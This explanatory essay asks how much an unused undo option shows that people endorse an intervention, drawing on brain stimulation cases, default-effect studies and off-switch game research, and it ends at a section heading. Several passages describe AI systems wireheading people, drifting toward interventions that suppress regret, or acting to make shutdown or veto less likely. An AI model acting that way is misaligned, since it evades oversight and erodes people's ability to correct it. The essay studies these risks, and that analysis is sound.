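# Is an unused undo option evidence that a person endorses an intervention?

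## What could it mean that nobody uses the undo option?

An undo option is a real, known and permitted way for a person to reverse something that others have done to them or arranged for them. Online shops offer one when they take returns, employers offer one when they let staff leave a pension scheme that enrolled them automatically, and surgeons can offer one when they implant brain electrodes that can be switched off. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have all found reasons to doubt that people who leave the option unused are happy with the change, although that is the obvious conclusion for whoever made it. The doubt matters more now that AI systems can change large numbers of people at once and keep a record of who objects.

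Suppose an AI system raises the everyday mood of 1,000 people, and each gets a button that restores the mood they had before. Everyone knows what the button does, pressing it takes no money or effort, and nobody has to give a reason. After a year, 30 people have pressed it and 970 never have.

In at least one real case, a doctor could raise a patient's mood by adjusting electrodes in his brain. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from one of the science writer Lone Frank's books, describes a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. His neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, asked him to rate his happiness from 1 to 10 at different voltages. He gave about 2 at one volt, 3 at two volts, and 10 at four volts, where he felt no anxiety at all. Five volts was too much, and his anxiety shot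 back up. They settled on three volts, which left him roughly normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused.

### Three people who did not press

Anna is one of the 970. In the spring she thought about the change, remembered what her evenings used to be like, asked her sister whether she seemed different, and decided not to press the button. She endorses the change and could readily explain why she kept it.

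Ben keeps his undo button in a kitchen drawer. He has no firm view about his mood. Now and then he thinks he ought to look into it, as he does with his gas tariff. He feels very little about leaving it, perhaps a twinge when he comes across the button, and he would have left any button in that drawer, whatever it undid.

Before the change, Carla would have pressed undo. She still remembers her reasons, but they no longer bother her. When she thinks of pressing it, the thought passes, because the system removed the discontent that would have moved her to act. She feels fine, and may well say sincerely that she is glad of the change. Anna and Carla could both honestly give the same answer to a survey.

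The log records the name and time of each button press, so it has no entry for Anna, Ben or Carla. They differ in what they would do if the effect stopped for a fortnight, if a letter demanded a yes or a no, or if someone offered them the change today for the first time. The log contains none of this, so any mixture of such people would produce the same total. The 970 people who never pressed the button could all be Annas, all be Carlas, or be 100 Annas and 870 Bens. Waiting another year might reveal a few of the Bens, who do get round to things eventually, but it would not reveal the Carlas. The 30 presses prove that the button works and that the change left at least some people able to want their old mood back. How strongly the 970 count as evidence of endorsement depends on how often people who endorse the change leave the button alone, compared with people who do not.

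### The terms

A person endorses a change when they understand the alternatives and judge that the change should stay. Suppose a firm moves a man to another city and offers him his old post back three years later. He endorses the move if he remembers well what life was like in the old city, weighs it against his present life, and decides to stay. Satisfaction is contentment with the present state, which a person can feel without judging it or knowing the alternatives.

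A default is what happens if a person does nothing, such as a new phone playing its preset ringtone. In the mood case, the raised mood is now the default, and the person has to act to reverse it. Ordinary inertia means staying put for reasons that existed before the intervention, such as inattention, effort or delay. For example, people keep paying for gyms they no longer visit. Induced inertia means staying put because the intervention itself weakened the wish, energy or ability to reverse it. For example, someone on sleeping pills may be too groggy in the morning to ring the doctor about coming off them.

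Antidepressants offer the nearest everyday model of a case like Carla's. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) reviews the evidence on a dulling of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which roughly 40% to over 60% of patients report, mostly in surveys that may overstate it. The review distinguishes blunting from apathy, a loss of motivation or initiative that either the drug or the illness can cause. Apathy often brings little distress, and patients often regard it neutrally. *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs frequently used in the treatment* summarises interviews by Price and colleagues with 38 patients on one common class of antidepressant. Patients described "just not caring" about things that used to matter to them, and some had run into trouble with money and work as a result.

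The same literature also contains a good deal of evidence on the other side. De las Cuevas reports that some patients find blunting protective, which gives them a reason to stay on the drug, while others find it bad enough to stop. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* cites a study of 316 patients with major depression in which 35% gave up treatment because of it. So many people can still want to stop taking a drug that has flattened their feelings. But that figure counts only those who noticed the blunting and acted, and doesn't show how many of the rest would have stopped if their feelings had been intact. Depression itself also drains initiative, so even a doctor who sees the patient in person may be unable to tell whether the inertia comes from the drug or from what remains of the illness.

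Sometimes an intervention impairs a person's ability to decide without changing what they want. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation caused lasting mania that medication could not control. While the device was on, his doctors did not consider him able to give informed consent. It is doubtful that an undo button would have helped him, and his not using it would have been almost no evidence that he endorsed the stimulation.

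Status quo bias is a preference for the present state just because it is the present state. Ben has no opinion about his old mood, so he need not have this bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire, received either a decorated mug or a chocolate bar, and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although the gifts were assigned at random and about half the students should have preferred the other one. Bostrom and Ord are careful with this result because people may grow fond of a mug, which is not a mistake. They put more weight on a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some without, who chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable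 service. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable kind. If the companies had swapped the two groups years earlier, their answers would presumably have swapped too. One of the 970 could therefore think about the button and sincerely conclude that the new mood is better, almost entirely because it is the mood they have now.

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what people want from what they choose. If a shopper takes apples when pears cost the same, an economist concludes that she prefers apples. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, trace the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 and observe that recommender systems, which pick the next song or video for a user, rely on it heavily. In the mood case, 970 people could have gone back and did not, so by this method they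 prefer the new mood. But the method assumes that the preference existed before the choice and that nothing changed it in the meantime. According to Franklin and colleagues, behaviour often comes first and creates the preference, and a recommender can shift the tastes of the users whose clicks it learns from. A system that acts on mood can change preferences much more directly.

### Content without endorsing, and the reverse

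A patient can be delighted with a change without having endorsed it in a way that settles whether to keep it. In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer (2011) examines a case that the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described to a Dutch newspaper. His team had implanted electrodes in a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The settings they tried did not reduce her compulsions but suddenly made her very happy, and she asked Denys to leave them as they were. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints and switched the device off.

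The patient was clearly satisfied. To decide whether she was better off, Schermer uses the philosopher L. W. Sumner's account of well-being, which requires both a feeling that one's life is satisfying and a judgement that it is going well. Both count only if the person knows the true conditions of her life and judges by her own values. Schermer thinks that a woman who understood that the current was producing her mood, and that her compulsions disabled her as much as ever, would probably not conclude that her life had improved. But Schermer allows that the patient might weigh all this and still prefer artificial happiness to the same disorder with added misery, which would be an endorsement. Her happiness alone does not show which of these is true. We have even less evidence about the 970, who did not speak up as this patient did.

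People can also endorse a change without enjoying it. A man six weeks into giving up cigarettes can be miserable and still have no intention of going back. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, give the example of patients who may endorse their drive to lose weight because they value thinness as an end, although neither the dieting nor the weight loss gives them any pleasure. Among the 970 there could be a woman who finds her steady cheerfulness faintly ridiculous and misses her old melancholy, but keeps the setting because she judges that she is a better mother with it. A satisfaction survey would count her as a failure of the programme, even though she left the undo option unused because she endorses the change.

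Maslen and colleagues also separate liking a thing, which is taking pleasure in it, from wanting it, which is being moved to pursue it. The two usually occur together, but some people with severe addictions report that they no longer like the drug they still want. This is a problem for revealed preference because wanting drives choice, so a choice can be good evidence that a person wants something but poor evidence that they enjoy the result or approve of it.

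How much the gap matters depends on what well-being is. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain count will say that Denys's patient was better off with the device on, and won't much care whether the 970 have judged anything. But even that person needs to know that the 970 feel good, and an unused button doesn't establish this, because someone like Ben might be mildly miserable and still not press it.

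### Wireheading, and why the button looks like a cure

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, defines wireheading as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly, rather than through the agent achieving its goals in the world. Reward normally tracks how well things are going, but a wirehead's reward can rise when nothing good has happened. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres through electrodes in their brains. Some kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst.

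The AI system in the running example might have raised people's mood by improving their sleep and getting them out to see friends, or it might have acted only on the feeling itself, which would be wireheading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the second possibility in 2014, and a commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, retells his argument that rewording a machine's instructions to rule out one harmful method leaves others open. A machine told to make people smile may paralyse their faces. If it is forbidden to touch the facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it may put electrodes in their pleasure centres and leave them in a permanent "bliss loop".

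An undo option lets anyone who dislikes the result go back, but the designer may still have to foresee bad ways of making people happy. The rats kept pressing even though they could always have stopped. A middle-aged American woman could have stopped too. *Pain* reported her case in 1986, and Nautilus recounts it. Her doctors had given her an electrode for chronic pain and a device to control the current. She found the stimulation erotic, turned it up nearly to full power and spent whole days on it over two years, neglecting her husband, her children and her hygiene. She developed an open sore on the finger that worked the control. Her family eventually pressed her to get help.

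Even so, the button helps people who still want out, and the 30 who pressed it have their old moods back. But the operator of the system will probably also use the record to decide things like whether to continue or to offer the change to another million people. If the operator counts silence as endorsement, the count will favour the wrong interventions. People who come to regret a merely enjoyable change will undo it, but hardly anyone will undo a change that also dulls regret, so the more thorough wireheading will score better. An AI system that learned from press counts could drift towards it without anybody intending that. An operator who treats the silence as uninformative avoids this mistake, but then the button only gives people a way out, and the operator still has to find out about the other 970 by some other means.

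## How much does an unused undo option prove?

Suppose 98% of the people who endorse the mood change go a year without pressing the undo button, as do 90% of the people who don't endorse it. Call these shares the two groups' silence rates. A few endorsers press the button out of curiosity, by accident, or to check that it works. Most non-endorsers don't press it, because some are like Ben and Carla and others want their old mood back but keep putting it off.

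These two figures are invented, and real ones differ between settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one reason why people who don't endorse an intervention may still rarely undo it. People who monitor automated systems, for example in aviation, tend to overlook problems the system fails to flag. The size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

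### One person

Suppose that, before anyone opens the log, one of the 1,000 people is as likely to endorse the change as not. Among 200 people like her, 100 endorse it and 100 do not. After a year, 98 of the endorsers and 90 of the non-endorsers have not pressed the undo button. If she hasn't pressed it either, she is one of these 188 people, 98 of whom endorse the change, so the chance that she endorses it has risen from 50% to 52%.

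Bayes' rule gives the general form. The probability that she endorses the change, given her silence, is the endorsers' silence rate times the prior probability of endorsement, divided by the overall probability of silence. The probability that she does not endorse it has the same form and the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves:

odds of endorsement after silence = odds before × (endorsers' silence rate ÷ non-endorsers' silence rate)

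The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 98 ÷ 90, or 1.09, so even odds become 1.09 to 1, which is 52%. The increase is also small for someone we already thought 90% likely to endorse the change. Her odds go from 9 to 1 to 9.8 to 1, or just under 91%. If only 20% of non-endorsers stayed silent, the ratio would be 4.9 and a 50% probability would rise to 83%. If both groups stayed silent at the same rate, whether 10% or 99%, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 50%.

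The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how many people who don't endorse the change would undo it. If 90% of them would leave the button unpressed, an unused undo option multiplies the odds of endorsement by at most 1.11, even if no endorser ever presses it. For it to multiply the odds by ten, at least 90% of non-endorsers must press the button.

Pressing undo is much stronger evidence than not pressing it. Of the same 200 people, 2 endorsers and 10 non-endorsers press, so a press counts 5 to 1 against endorsement and lowers the estimate that a person endorses the intervention from 50% to 17%. Not pressing is weak evidence because we would expect it whether or not she endorses the intervention, while a press is rare among non-endorsers and rarer still among endorsers. The estimate rises by about 2 points for the 188 people who don't press and falls by about 33 points for the 12 who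 do, so the average change is zero. The changes must cancel out, because if we expected the log to move our estimate in one direction on average, we should already have moved it.

The figure of 5 to 1 also depends on endorsers rarely pressing undo. If a tenth of them pressed it just to remember what the old mood was like, a press would be no evidence of whether someone endorses the intervention.

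### A thousand people

We can learn more from how many people in a group stay silent than from one person's silence. If half of the 1,000 people endorsed the change, and 98% of endorsers and 90% of everyone else stay silent, we would expect about 940 silent people. In fact 970 were silent, so the share of endorsers, q, is probably higher than half. Solving 0.98q + 0.90(1 − q) = 0.97 gives q = 87.5%. Once we know that share, learning that a particular member was silent raises the probability that she endorses the change only to about 88%.

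The estimate depends heavily on the silence rate we assume for non-endorsers. If 95% of them stay silent, we would estimate from the same 970 people that 67% of the group endorse the change. At 96% the estimate falls to 50%, and at 97% it falls to zero. In a group this size, chance will also shift the count, often by five people and occasionally by ten. The table shows the effect of a shift of ten.

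| Silence rate among non-endorsers | Estimated endorsers if 960 are silent | If 970 are silent | If 980 are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 95% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 96% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a difference of twenty people out of 1,000 separates unanimous endorsement from none. A larger trial would reduce the effect of chance but would not determine the silence rate. An operator who tried the system on a million people and counted 970,000 silent ones would still not know whether to use the 90% or the 96% rate.

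Induced inertia can easily account for a gap of that size. Suppose that non-endorsers with ordinary inertia stay silent 90% of the time, and that the mood change makes three in five non-endorsers like Carla, who never press undo. The combined rate of silence is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 100%, or 96%. An operator who had correctly measured the 90% on a change that didn't affect motivation would still be wrong to use it here. If the change made non-endorsers press less often than curious endorsers did, the likelihood ratio would fall below 1, and silence would count slightly against endorsement.

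### A second silent year

Whether another year of silence adds evidence of endorsement depends on why people were silent in the first year. Suppose that each year, non-endorsers have an independent one-in-ten chance of pressing the button and endorsers have a one-in-fifty chance. Each silent year then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.09, so a starting probability of 50% rises to 54% after two silent years and 70% after ten. Ben's case may be a bit like this, since every year brings another chance that he will clear out the kitchen drawer.

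Now suppose that everyone who will ever press does so in the first year. Neither endorsers nor non-endorsers press after that, so the ratio for each later year is 1 and the estimate stays at 52%.

A mixture of Bens and Carlas falls in between, though closer to the second case than one might expect. Suppose that of 100 non-endorsers, 60 are like Carla and never press, and 40 are like Ben and have a one-in-ten chance of pressing each year. After ten years, about 74 are still silent, including all 60 Carlas. About 82 of every 100 endorsers are also still silent. Endorsers are therefore about 1.1 times as likely as non-endorsers to stay silent for the whole decade, so ten years of silence raises the estimate from 50% to between 52% and 53%.

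A machine can easily read too much into a repeated choice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives an example from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what she does and tries to help her get it. In the example, a human repeatedly chooses between a better and a worse action. Because she makes the same choice every time, the machine becomes sure that it predicts her perfectly, even if its model of her values is wrong. It would be a similar mistake to treat ten years of not undoing a mood change as ten separate pieces of evidence that a person endorses her new mood.

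People may also get worse at judging as time passes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills that oversight needs. If something similar happens to people who live with a changed mood, a larger share of non-endorsers will stay silent over time, and a later year of silence will be weaker evidence of endorsement than an earlier one. A second year adds the most evidence when something during it has made the person decide again.

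### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked on a closely related problem, how much a machine gains by letting a person stop it. They worried that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Their solution was to make the machine unsure what the goal is.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the human, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U, at least roughly, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's payoff is whatever the human gets, so the two have no conflict of interest. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action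 and wait. The human then either presses the off switch, which yields 0, or lets the robot go ahead, which yields U.

Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who presses the switch whenever U is negative and otherwise leaves it alone. Her choice is therefore always right, so the robot never does worse by waiting for it, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting avoids the expected harm that acting at once would do in the bad cases and keeps the expected benefit that switching off would lose in the good ones. A robot that didn't wait would take the better of acting and switching off, so its gain from waiting is the smaller of these two amounts.

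Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 or −10 to a human, with equal odds. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. Waiting for a fully attentive human is worth 5, because half the time she allows a gain of 10 and half the time she prevents a loss. If she instead leaves the switch alone 98% of the time when the action is good and 90% of the time when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.90 × 10, which is 0.4. If the two rates are equal, waiting is worth 0, because her choice doesn't depend on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare switching a robot off in this way to a lightning strike, which also switches robots off regardless of what they were doing.

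In this example the value of waiting is five times the difference between the silence rates, while the strength of the evidence depends on their ratio. The ratios also affect whether the robot should wait once it has its own opinion about the action. With silence rates of 98% and 90%, a robot that thinks the action 70% likely to be good should wait, though it gains only 0.16 by doing so. A robot that thinks the action 90% likely to be good should go ahead without asking. The threshold is 83%, or odds of 5 to 1, because a press counts 5 to 1 against the action, and a more confident robot would still think the action probably good after she had pressed. A robot that gives the action less than a 48% chance of being good should switch off, because her silence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09, too little to raise that chance above 50%. With the fully attentive human, the robot should wait at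 any level of confidence short of certainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for human error. In their model, a noisily rational human leaves the switch alone with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to 0, she is almost never wrong, and when β is very large, she presses the switch about half the time, whatever U is. She makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake.

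This formula doesn't fit someone like Ben, because it makes the two kinds of error equally likely when the stakes are equal. If a person allows an action worth +10 in 98% of cases, the formula implies that she allows an action worth −10 in only 2%, and waiting for her is worth 4.8. But inertia makes people fail to press the switch when they should, and they rarely press it when they shouldn't. To get 98% and 90% out of the formula, we have to add a constant bonus for leaving the switch alone of about 36 points, more than three times the harm she is failing to prevent.

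Theorem 2 gives the robot's gain from waiting for any pattern of human error, if its belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the gain from waiting over the next-best option, so the robot should wait when Δ is positive. The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is. π is the probability that the human leaves the switch alone, which may depend on U, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is the average of π′ over everything the robot thinks possible, so it measures how closely her leaving the switch alone is related to what is good for her. |μ| is how strongly the robot already favors or opposes the action. Pr(C) is the probability that she goes against the robot's expectation, either by pressing the switch when it expects the action to be good or by allowing the action when it expects it to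 be bad.

The first term is what the robot gains because she doesn't overrule it at random, and the second is what it would lose if she did. If μ is 0, only the first term is left. Suppose σ is 10 and her silence rate rises in a straight line from 90% at U = −10 to 98% at U = +10, a slope of 0.004 per point. The gain is then about 10² × 0.004 = 0.4, the same as before.

The theorem also explains why uncertainty does not always make a robot defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be a bad idea, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's presses would have almost nothing to do with whether it was driving well. They also warn designers against making a robot unsure of everything just to keep it obedient, because it would then be of little use.

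In the off-switch game, the human decides before the robot acts, so the action can't have shaped her answer. With an undo button, the mood system acts first, so it has already changed the person who decides whether to press. The function π can represent a human who is careless or confused, but it models her as she was before the action.

### What later work changes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaces the noisy human with one who makes the right choice with probability p, on the grounds that any kind of irrationality amounts to some chance of choosing wrongly. This probability is closer to a silence rate, if p can vary from case to case. With the figures used here, p is 98% for a person who endorses the change and 10% for one who does not.

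*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the original result: that the players meet only once, that the human is rational, and that her answer takes no time or effort. It finds that small changes to these assumptions can produce a machine that no longer accepts correction. *Human Control* (2023), reviewing the earlier literature, adds that a machine with wrong starting beliefs about the human can ignore an instruction that would have corrected an important error. All of these assumptions, including accurate starting beliefs, are doubtful in the mood case, where people live with the button for years and have other things to do, and the system may be mistaken about what they want.

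Even a perfectly rational person's silence can provide no evidence if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. Matching code scores +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes 1.0 and scores −5, while code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0 and scores −1.

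If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of -1 for her, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The average payoff of this policy is 1. She lets the code run in one of the two situations where it would help and in one of the two where it would do harm, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Her permission is useful because it reveals which version she has, but it isn't evidence that the code will work. The assistant can raise the average payoff to 7/4 by running old code without asking and asking only about modern code.

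Garber and colleagues prove that a machine never loses anything by waiting for a human who knows everything it knows. When the human knows only part of it, learning more can make the machine consult them less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the woman can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it stops asking about one kind of code, because the two of them can now do better by splitting the decisions. In another example, giving the assistant less information also makes it ask less often. So we can't tell how well informed people are from how often a machine consults them. We also can't tell whether the 970 people know about a side effect that the system has detected from the fact that they are free to press undo.

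Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, change the game so that the human first sends the robot a record of her choices, from which it estimates what she values. They prove that with a fallible human, the robot will defer only if it keeps track of how uncertain that estimate is. In 1,000 simulations, robots that worked from a single best guess never deferred. When answering is a burden to the human, a robot with no uncertainty will never ask, even if she is perfectly rational. At silence rates of 98% and 90%, even a small burden would matter, since an answer that took more than 0.4 points' worth of her time would not be worth giving.

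Benavoli and colleagues also consider someone who can't rank two options because each is better in its own way. If she has to choose, she may choose differently on different days, and the robot will mistake this for irrationality. One of the 970 might be unable to rank calm against her old restlessness. She has not judged that the change should stay, so she does not endorse it. If a letter required her to answer yes or no, she would have very little basis for her answer.

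A person may leave an undo option unused because she never looked at the action. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a repeated game in which, at each step, a machine chooses whether to act or ask and a human chooses whether to trust it or check. The human can change the machine's plan only when it asks and she checks. Otherwise the plan goes ahead whether or not she would approve. Overman and Bayati treat trust as a sensible way to save effort, and they give conditions under which the machine's freedom does her no harm. But only the steps where the machine asked and she checked can be evidence that she approved.

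Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether machines still defer to people when several machines interact. Two systems that would each wait for approval if alone may both stop waiting if each expects the other to act first, because each then loses by waiting.

All of these models take the human's silence rate as given, but a machine may be able to change it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a result that Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably act to make a press less likely, rather than leave the button alone or try to press it itself.

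Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a machine that cares about human welfare and regards its goal as settled has no reason to destroy the people who can overrule it, but still has a reason to make them less likely to do so, since that need not harm anybody. Clark acknowledges that it is disputed how many real systems are this sure of their goals, and a machine that is properly unsure should defer instead. In the mood case, a system that is sure of its goal might raise the share of non-endorsers who leave the button unused from 90% to 96%. If half of the 1,000 people endorsed the change throughout, the number of unused buttons would rise from 940 to 970, and an operator still relying on the 90% figure would conclude that endorsement had risen from 50% to 87.5%.

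## How often do people keep an arrangement they did not choose, even a harmful one?

Silence rates of 98% and 90% for a mood change are guesses, but economists have measured how often people keep real arrangements they did not choose. Much of the evidence comes from the 401(k), an American workplace pension into which employees pay part of their salary. Employees used to have to sign up. Some firms then began to enrol new staff automatically, at a contribution rate and in a fund that the firm picked, unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after one large US company made this change.

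Fifteen months after the switch to automatic enrolment, pension participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher across the company, according to a later summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. Recruits hired before and after the switch were all free to join or leave. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the default determined whether at least 48 of every 100 recruits saved. Taking silence for endorsement would mean concluding that these employees didn't want a pension before the switch but did want one afterwards.

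Many automatically enrolled employees also kept the firm's default contribution rate and fund, a combination that few earlier recruits had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. An employee who trusts the firm's judgement has a reason to keep the default, but she hasn't compared the alternatives herself.

The effect extends beyond American office workers. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as offering to add 50% to whatever employees saved.

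### What happens to the savings later

Automatic enrolment has a much smaller effect on savings than on enrolment. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from over 100 US pension plans and a panel of British households. Automatic enrolment clearly raised contributions after 12 months, but much of the gain had disappeared by 36 months.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared 62,430 people hired by nine firms in the year after the firms introduced an automatic savings policy with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from first-year contributions, as people might after reading early studies, gave an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% once the researchers accounted for people outside the automatic schemes raising their own contributions, many employees leaving before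 they had earned the full employer contribution, and leavers cashing out 42% of their balances. The researchers acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, though figures from larger datasets point the same way.

If many people would have joined the scheme within a few years anyway, the default only brought their choice forward, and they may well endorse it. But the enrolment records don't distinguish them from colleagues who would never have joined.

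People also undo some defaults readily. Several firms in the study raised employees' contributions automatically each year unless they opted out. Across 21 such plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An earlier study found acceptance of about 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase arrived. At Vanguard, a large plan administrator, acceptance was 60% to 63% over three years. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their sample noticed the date of each increase more. In Britain, opt-outs from workplace pensions did not rise significantly as the minimum contribution went from 2% to 8% of income, but the employer contribution that people lost by opting out also rose, from 1% to 3% of income.

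### The average default effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). According to Columbia Business School, where three of the four authors worked, people facing two options choose the preselected one about 27% more. A separate meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimated a shift of 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

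Results vary widely around the average. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that 98% of the variation among the 58 studies reflects real differences rather than chance, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. We therefore can't apply the silence rate from one setting to another.

Researchers also dispute whether the published studies are a fair sample. Journals are more likely to print a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so an average of published results can be too high. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, such as setting a default, that leave every option open. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* reports that their analysis covered over 200 studies and over 440 effect sizes, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations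 along with moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a stronger correction for that bias and found no evidence of an effect on average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also interpreted the data differently from Mertens and colleagues.

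Some nudges do seem to work, though modestly. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared academic papers with 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", which test such ideas for governments. Nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and by 1.4 points in the units' trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos had access to all of the units' trials, including those with disappointing results.

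The dispute is mostly about nudges in general, and defaults could have a large effect even if the average across reminders, labels and reworded letters is near zero. Publication bias could still have inflated the figure of 0.68, but it is less likely to explain a shift of 40 or 48 points in the records of whole workforces.

According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people are more susceptible to a nudge towards something they already wanted, and telling them about the nudge makes no difference. If defaults generally worked this way, endorsers would stay silent noticeably more often than non-endorsers, so silence would be some evidence of endorsement. A study of American drug insurance tested something close to this, with more at stake than in most experiments.

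### Drug plans drawn by lot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65, covers prescription drugs through private plans under Part D. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied members on low incomes, for whom the government pays the premium of any plan that charges no more than a set subsidy. These members pay only a few dollars per prescription, so the main difference between plans is which drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

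When such a person turns 65, the programme picks one of the free plans for her at random. She gets a letter naming the plan, and she can choose another before her cover starts or at the beginning of any month afterwards. An official website suggests plans that suit the drugs she takes.

Only 16% of members chose a different plan before their cover started, and the rest went into the plan they had drawn. After five years, 55% had still never made a choice of their own. Lucky draws can't explain this, because most members had at least five free plans, so no more than about one in five would have drawn their favourite. That leaves roughly a third of members who spent five years in a plan that wasn't their favourite without ever choosing. Some of them lost nothing by it, because every plan on offer covered their drugs.

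Brot-Goldberg and colleagues used the subsidy rules to study what happens when the default changes. Insurers submit their premiums each year, and the government then sets the subsidy at the regional average. A plan whose premium is above the subsidy is no longer free. Members who were randomly assigned to that plan receive a letter in October saying that they will move to another randomly chosen plan in January unless they act. Members of a plan whose premium is below the subsidy stay where they are unless they act. Insurers can't predict the subsidy exactly, so whether a premium falls just above or just below it is close to random.

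Fewer than 1% of members just below the line changed plans, compared with about 97% just above it, nearly all because the programme moved them. Those members could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month. The charge did put some people off, since members who had originally chosen their own plan, and whose default was always to stay, were also more likely to leave once it stopped being free. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the charge accounts for at most a quarter of the effect.

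The members who moved had something very close to an undo option. They knew the old plan from experience and could return to it the next month for a small price, but only 0.5% did so within the year. If inaction showed endorsement, nearly everyone below the line approved of staying in their plan and nearly everyone above it of leaving, although the two groups were much the same in age, health and spending.

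The study also gives reason to doubt that people stayed mainly because switching was a nuisance. People who hated the bother of a new plan would be expected to pay the few dollars to avoid one, but hardly anyone did.

Members who faced reassignment spent 6.4% less on drugs on average, or about $213 a year less, than members just below the line. The gap lasted at least two years. Some members who faced reassignment probably switched to cheaper drugs that worked as well. If all drugs of the same type were perfect substitutes, the real loss would be 2.1%. Other medical spending, which might have gone up if people had become sicker, rose only slightly, and the estimate is imprecise. The study therefore shows that people lost medicines they had been taking, but not that their health suffered.

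### Did people in worse plans leave more often?

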